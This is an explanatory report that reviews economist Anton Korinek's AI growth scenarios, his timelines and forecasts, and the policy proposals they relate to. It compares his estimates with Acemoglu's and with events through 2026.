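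A consumption tax would still raise money from people who live off their investments, and it would not discourage companies from building useful machines. But poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so displaced workers might pay back much of their basic income in tax. If the economy used most of its output to build more machines and people consumed only a small part, the tax would also raise too little, and governments would have to tax the machines.

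In the same lecture, Korinek said that steering technology had an important role, and maybe slowing it down did too, because creating so many winners and losers at once would be hugely disruptive. He described the main economic problem as weighing the expected cost of a disaster against the benefits of AI. Both involve human lives, since AI might kill people or help them live much longer. His complaint that a few executives are making this choice for everyone is an economic argument as well as a moral one, because economists generally expect people to take too much risk when some of the cost falls on outsiders (an externality).

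### What policymakers have taken up

Congress came closest to Korinek's first recommendation in March 2026, when Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*. Rounds had been one of the forum's four hosts. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Jay Obernolte introduced a House version in April. In July, Warner's office still described the commission only as introduced legislation. If the bills do not pass, they will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

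The commission would have ten voting members, chosen by the leaders of both parties in Congress. Within seven months, it would estimate how AI will change employment in each industry over five and ten years, and whether AI will raise or lower federal revenue. Six months later, it would recommend changes to education, retraining, unemployment insurance and taxes. Its work would cover much of what Korinek wanted studied.

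But the bill would not require the commission to consider AGI or plan for more than one future. The commission could publish a single set of estimates and state how confident it was, which is close to what Korinek warned against. The bill also includes no seed UBI and no operational plan from the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services.

It isn't clear that Korinek influenced the bill. Sen. Mark Warner's press release, *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (2026), lists many backers, including UVA's president and Atkinson's ITIF, but does not mention Korinek. Rounds may have remembered the idea from the forum, or he and Warner may have arrived at it on their own, since Congress often uses commissions to approach problems it doesn't yet understand.

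Strain's institute, AEI, is also helping the Urban Institute, another Washington think tank, host its *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*, a private project to help the country prepare for "multiple possible AI futures". That goal is closer to Korinek's scenario planning than anything in the Senate bill is, but again there is no evidence that it came from him.

Other lawmakers have proposed paying for the disruption more directly. In September 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill to make the companies that benefit most from AI contribute to a trust fund for workers. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that a month later, Senator Ron Wyden proposed doubling unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. Like the seed UBI, Wyden's plan would expand automatically, but it would do nothing for people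 who keep working at much lower pay.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr also used scenarios in February 2026, when he described three futures for AI, according to *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios* (Gioino, 2026). In one, AI spreads gradually and most workers adapt. In another, a "jobless boom" makes many people "essentially unemployable", and society has to rethink the safety net. These two resemble Korinek's historical and AGI scenarios. In the third, which Korinek's Senate statement did not include, AI disappoints investors and the danger moves to the financial system. Gioino's article does not mention Korinek, and central banks were using scenarios long before he recommended them.

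Korinek's research has reached Congress in one clear case, though on a different subject. Sarah Myers West, who co-leads the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. In the first footnote of her testimony in *AI and the American Dream*, she cited a paper by Korinek and Jai Vipra to support her claim that a few Silicon Valley firms control the industry. The citation doesn't show that senators acted on the paper. She also warned about the industry's debts and about harm to workers and consumers.

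Korinek's most visible public effort since the forum came on July 13, 2026, when he and three other economists organized Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed the statement, including 16 Nobel laureates. They agreed that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, that it could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and much faster, and that people must act now to steer it in a direction that complements workers. Korinek added that waiting for certainty "means arriving too late". (Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, also credited him with the line in the headline, but the organizers' own announcement attributes it to Tom Cunningham.)

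Acemoglu's signature was a notable success because he had firmly disagreed with Korinek at Brookings two years earlier. Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI's recent acceleration had surprised him and that AI could definitely do 10 percent of jobs within ten years. He still thought some AI executives' forecasts were unrealistic.

The organizers won such broad support partly by leaving out nearly everything Korinek had asked of the Senate. The statement contains no scenarios with probabilities and no proposals for a basic income or taxes. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed it, told Guggenheim that it was "too weak" because it gave the government no principle to follow.

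## How have his scenarios and forecasts changed, and how do they compare with events?

Korinek has spoken about AGI with growing urgency since 2023, but the dates in his scenarios have hardly moved. He made one clear short-term forecast, that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) would affect economic statistics by April 2026. He later said this was too early. It is too soon to judge most of his larger claims about growth.

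### Did his timelines get shorter?

At the San Francisco Fed in April 2025, Korinek again offered three scenarios. In the mildest, AI raises productivity about as much as the internet boom did. In the others, AGI arrives in 10 to 20 years or in 2 to 5. These timelines sound shorter than the 20 years and 5 years he had given the Senate, but they start from a later date, so the predicted arrival dates did not necessarily move earlier.

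| When he spoke | What he said | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI can do all work tasks in 20 years | 2043 |
| November 2023 | AI can do all cognitive work within 5 years | By late 2028 |
| April 2025 | AGI in 10 to 20 years | 2035 to 2045 |
| April 2025 | AGI in 2 to 5 years | 2027 to 2030 |
| September 2025 | The AI labs' public timelines are "not too wrong" | None given |
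| April 2026 | A takeoff in the next couple of years is "quite likely" | About 2028 |
| April 2026 | Very fast growth will come, perhaps in 3 years or 10 | 2029 or 2036 |
| September 2026 | A growth explosion could come within 3 years if AI research is fully automated | Depends on the automation |

The fast scenario ended later in the 2025 version than in the Senate version. The slow scenario could come sooner, but it also required less of machines. In the Senate version they had to do all work, including physical work, while in the 2025 version they only had to do what a brain can do.

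Korinek changed his mind more about which scenario was likely. He told the Senate only that each had a probability of at least 10 percent. In September 2025, he told Sablik that AI might take a little longer than the labs expected, but not much. In April 2026, he told Clearer Thinking that some sort of takeoff was quite likely soon, and that a long delay from running out of money for bigger models did not look likely.

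Greenberg described a takeoff as a loop in which AI improves itself and productivity rises rapidly, and Korinek agreed. This is different from AGI. The loop could begin in software years before it transformed the rest of the economy, which may be why Korinek expected a takeoff soon but still allowed ten years for very fast growth.

He had explained this lag in San Francisco. The AI part of the economy is small, so even if it grows explosively, total growth changes slowly at first. For example, if AI is 1 percent of the economy and doubles every year while everything else grows by 2 percent, total growth is about 3 percent in the first year but almost 15 percent in the fifth. Ordinary growth today is therefore weak evidence of whether his fast scenario is right.

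### What he predicted in 2023

Korinek told Greenberg that three years earlier he had helped write a piece predicting 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year for a decade, which would leave the economy about 16 percent larger. But *Machines of mind* (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023) used 1.5 percent as its baseline, taken from the Congressional Budget Office's projection of productivity growth, and not as an estimate of AI's effect.

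They assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work was 60 percent of the economy. Multiplying the two gives an 18 percent gain. They said this might take "a decade or two", which works out to between 0.8 and 1.7 percentage points a year. Korinek's recollection falls within that range.

The essay also counted faster innovation, which its authors considered more important in the long run and which Korinek mentioned to Greenberg. If AI helps people invent things and put inventions to use, productivity keeps growing faster after the initial gain is complete. Their chart added a full percentage point of growth a year for this, which would bring the total gain to about 30 percent after ten years. The essay gives little support for a boost that large. In its worked example, the people behind innovation become 20 percent more productive, and growth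 rises from 2 to 2.4 percent. To add a full point to a baseline of 1.5 percent, those people would have to become about two-thirds more productive.

The 2023 calculation's 60 percent share for cognitive work also looks high. In the September 2026 scenarios paper, Korinek and colleagues class 62 percent of workers as cognitive. Workers receive only 60 percent of national income, so cognitive workers' pay is about 37 percent of the economy. Using that share, the 2023 calculation gives 11 percent instead of 18, before counting any extra investment.

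Baily and his co-authors called their numbers illustrative. They also described a Goldman Sachs forecast, that AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent, as reasonable. A reader could take any figure from 7 to 30 percent from the essay, so it is hard to say what result would prove it wrong.

### Why Acemoglu's number is so much smaller

Korinek contrasted his estimate with Acemoglu's, which he gave as 0.07 percent of extra GDP a year and called "a rounding error". That is about 0.7 percent over a decade, which matches an early draft of Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. A 2024 Marginal Revolution post with the same title quoted the draft as predicting a gain of 0.71 percent over ten years. The later version of the paper lowered the upper limit to 0.66 percent.

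Both figures are productivity gains. GDP would rise by more because companies would also invest in new equipment. Korinek's 2026 paper treats Acemoglu's estimate as only slightly below a 1.6 percent gain in GDP, so Korinek's description on the podcast made Acemoglu sound more pessimistic than he is.

Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving per task. In his op-ed *Don't Believe the AI Hype*, he took the savings from experiments with writing tasks and customer service, where AI tools cut labor costs by 27 percent and total costs by 14.4 percent. He estimated that AI would affect 4.6 percent of tasks, and 4.6 percent of 14.4 percent is 0.66 percent.

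Korinek mainly objects that Acemoglu's analysis assumes AI will remain only as capable as it was when Acemoglu wrote. Korinek thinks the speed of improvement matters more than AI's abilities on any one date. His criticism is fair for the estimated savings, which Acemoglu based on tools that were already available.

Korinek's and Acemoglu's estimates differ mostly in how much work they assume AI affects. The 2023 Brookings essay assumed a saving about twice as large as Acemoglu's but applied it to 13 times as much of the economy. Holding AI's abilities fixed doesn't explain most of the disagreement, because Korinek also expected large gains from the models of the time. In slides for a central bank audience in September 2023, Korinek (2023) said that those models could by themselves make cognitive workers over 10 percent more productive. Even if cognitive work is only 37 percent of the economy,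 that is a gain of nearly 4 percent, more than five times Acemoglu's.

Economists can also use Acemoglu's method without holding its inputs fixed. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied it to newer studies and a wider range of occupations. Korinek used a version of it in 2026 with inputs that grow every year.

### The 2026 scenarios

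Korinek and colleagues, including the Stanford economist Charles Jones, divide the economy into cognitive occupations and all others. AI affects only the first group. As it spreads, some cognitive workers lose their jobs and have to look for work elsewhere, which takes time.

The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it for them, how much it saves and how often it replaces the worker. In the middle scenario, AI can help with 30 percent of work tasks by 2030, and people use it for 40 percent of those, so it is involved in 12 percent of all work. The table shows the results for the start of 2030.

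| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | – | 35% | 57% | More than 100% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
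| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The three scenarios are not meant as predictions and have no probabilities attached. All of them start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026 and differ little before 2028, so today's data can't show which one is right. Readers can enter their own assumptions in an online tool, Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*.

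In the AGI scenarios Korinek presented in San Francisco, wages eventually collapse. Even the extreme scenario here is milder in some ways. The average wage rises by 9.7 percent, because robots don't improve much and the shortage of people for physical work raises their pay. But this result depends on how easily the economy can add computers and other capital. The average wage ends up 9.2 percent lower than it would be without AI if capital is much harder to add than assumed, and 30 percent higher if the supply is unlimited.

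The unemployment figures depend just as much on how fast employers cut pay. If wages for cognitive work adjusted immediately, they would fall by 42 percent in the extreme scenario, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

Innovation, which the 2023 essay treated as the more important source of growth, adds less than 1 percent to productivity in every scenario. The authors say innovation's true effect is probably larger, because the model leaves out most of the ways AI could speed up its own development. That omission also means the model can't test Korinek's claim that automated research could set off a growth explosion.

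The authors also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The typical respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of eight cognitive tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. The authors then ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 people who had answered every question it required. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI. This shows that the middle scenario fits what many Americans expect, but not that it is likely.

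### Would workers as a group lose anything?

In the extreme scenario, labor's share of income falls by a quarter, from 60 to 45 percent, but workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because the economy is 32 percent larger than it would have been. If output without AI is 1, workers earn 0.60 without AI and 0.45 × 1.32 = 0.594 with it.

The calculation is from the scenarios paper, and the economist Alex Tabarrok centered his response on it. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) argued that labor income need not shrink when labor's share of income does, a point Korinek had also made to Greenberg. But if workers' total pay doesn't change, the owners of capital receive all of the extra output, and in this scenario their income rises by 81 percent.

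There are large transfers between workers within this total. Cognitive workers as a group lose 31 percent of their pay, while other workers gain nearly the same amount. Higher pay for electricians does not help an accountant who loses her job. The model probably understates her loss, because it assumes that she immediately earns as much as everyone else in her new occupation once she finds work.

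Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income would take about 9 percent of GDP a year, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare. They say compensation on this scale for technological change has no precedent. Tabarrok thinks they are too pessimistic, because some of the shift between occupations would happen as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead. He admits that this would not help much by 2030.

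He also suggests shifting taxes from labor to consumption. If workers do 45 percent of the spending, they save a dollar in income tax for every 45 cents they pay in consumption tax. But someone without a job pays no tax on wages and would still pay more at the store. Tabarrok accepts that the unemployed would need payments as well.

He cites American unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, as evidence that governments can act quickly. Those payments show that Congress can spend a lot in an emergency, but the extreme scenario would require more than three times as much for longer.

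Tabarrok also ran the model for ten years and found that only the modest scenario required any net transfer to workers as a group. This is weaker evidence than the results for 2030. The authors stopped at 2030 largely because their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could hurt the workers who gain in the extreme scenario.

### The forecast that came due

In San Francisco on April 22, 2025, Korinek said his median expectation was that AI agents would noticeably affect productivity and the labor market within 12 months. He also expected the productivity gain to appear in macroeconomic statistics. He stressed that he had little confidence in this forecast, but it is the easiest of his forecasts to check.

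His productivity forecast appears to have failed. In an interview published in September 2026, Korinek told Cole that from a macroeconomic perspective "you can't really see AI anywhere yet", whether in growth, productivity or unemployment. Zhao (2026) reported on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that productivity had still not surged that month and that American unemployment was 4.1 percent.

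Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh was slightly more positive in July. FedScoop's *Fed chair says AI ‘hasn’t displaced workers’ so far, has boosted productivity* (2026) reports that he told a House committee that recent data suggested AI had made workers "a bit more productive". He said it was too early to know whether this would last.

Korinek also told Cole that the huge sums going into data centers would be hard to justify if AI had stopped improving last year. But this spending reflects investors' expectations of AI and doesn't show that AI has already made the economy more productive.

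Korinek predicted that official statistics would show a gain, so his warning in the same talk that they miss much of what AI does is a weak defense of his forecast. A better defense is that AI's benefits may be replacing those of earlier information technology. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out that the boost from that technology is fading, so productivity growth will rise only if AI more than makes up for the loss.

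The 2023 essay had given another reason to expect a delay. Companies often have to retrain workers and reorganize before a new technology raises productivity, which can even fall in the meantime. Korinek's 12-month forecast left little time for these changes.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the 2026 scenarios paper, gave much the same explanation at a Harvard event in September 2026. According to Zhao, McCrory estimated that current models, used as they are now, could add 1.8 percentage points to American labor productivity growth if the gains spread through the economy over the next ten years. Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, replied that the parts of the economy AI has not automated could hold back explosive growth.

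The labor market part of Korinek's forecast is harder to judge because he never said how large an effect would count as noticeable. Warsh said AI had not displaced workers so far. Korinek and colleagues describe its labor market effects as relatively muted and the evidence on starting wages in the most exposed occupations as mixed. Korinek could claim to be right if AI had lowered starting pay in a few occupations.

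He did better with another forecast from the same talk. He gave a less than 20 percent chance that AI investment would slow over the next 12 months, perhaps even into "a little bit of an AI mini winter". He later said that investment had kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. The forecast was a safe one, so its success is only weak evidence of good judgment.

### What events can't settle yet

Korinek gave each of the three Senate scenarios only a minimum probability, so no outcome could contradict them. The 2025 and 2026 scenarios have no probabilities. They can still be useful for planning, but he deserves no credit if one of them comes true. The 2023 growth estimate covers at least a decade, and checking it in 2033 will require guessing how fast the economy would have grown without AI.

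His April 2026 statement about a takeoff comes closer to a real forecast. He will have been wrong about what was "quite likely" if, by about 2028, AI has not begun to improve itself in a way that rapidly raises productivity. He told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how fast AI was improving and how quickly businesses were adopting it.

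His case for a takeoff depends on AI speeding up its own development. In April 2026, he told Greenberg that AI systems were probably close to being able to improve themselves, and closest in software. In September, according to Zhao, McCrory said that the range of tasks AI models can complete on their own was doubling about every four to seven months. That is fast progress, but the figure doesn't show how much of it came from AI's own work rather than from human researchers and extra computing power.

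The difference matters because Korinek's three-year path to a growth explosion assumes that machines do all of the research.
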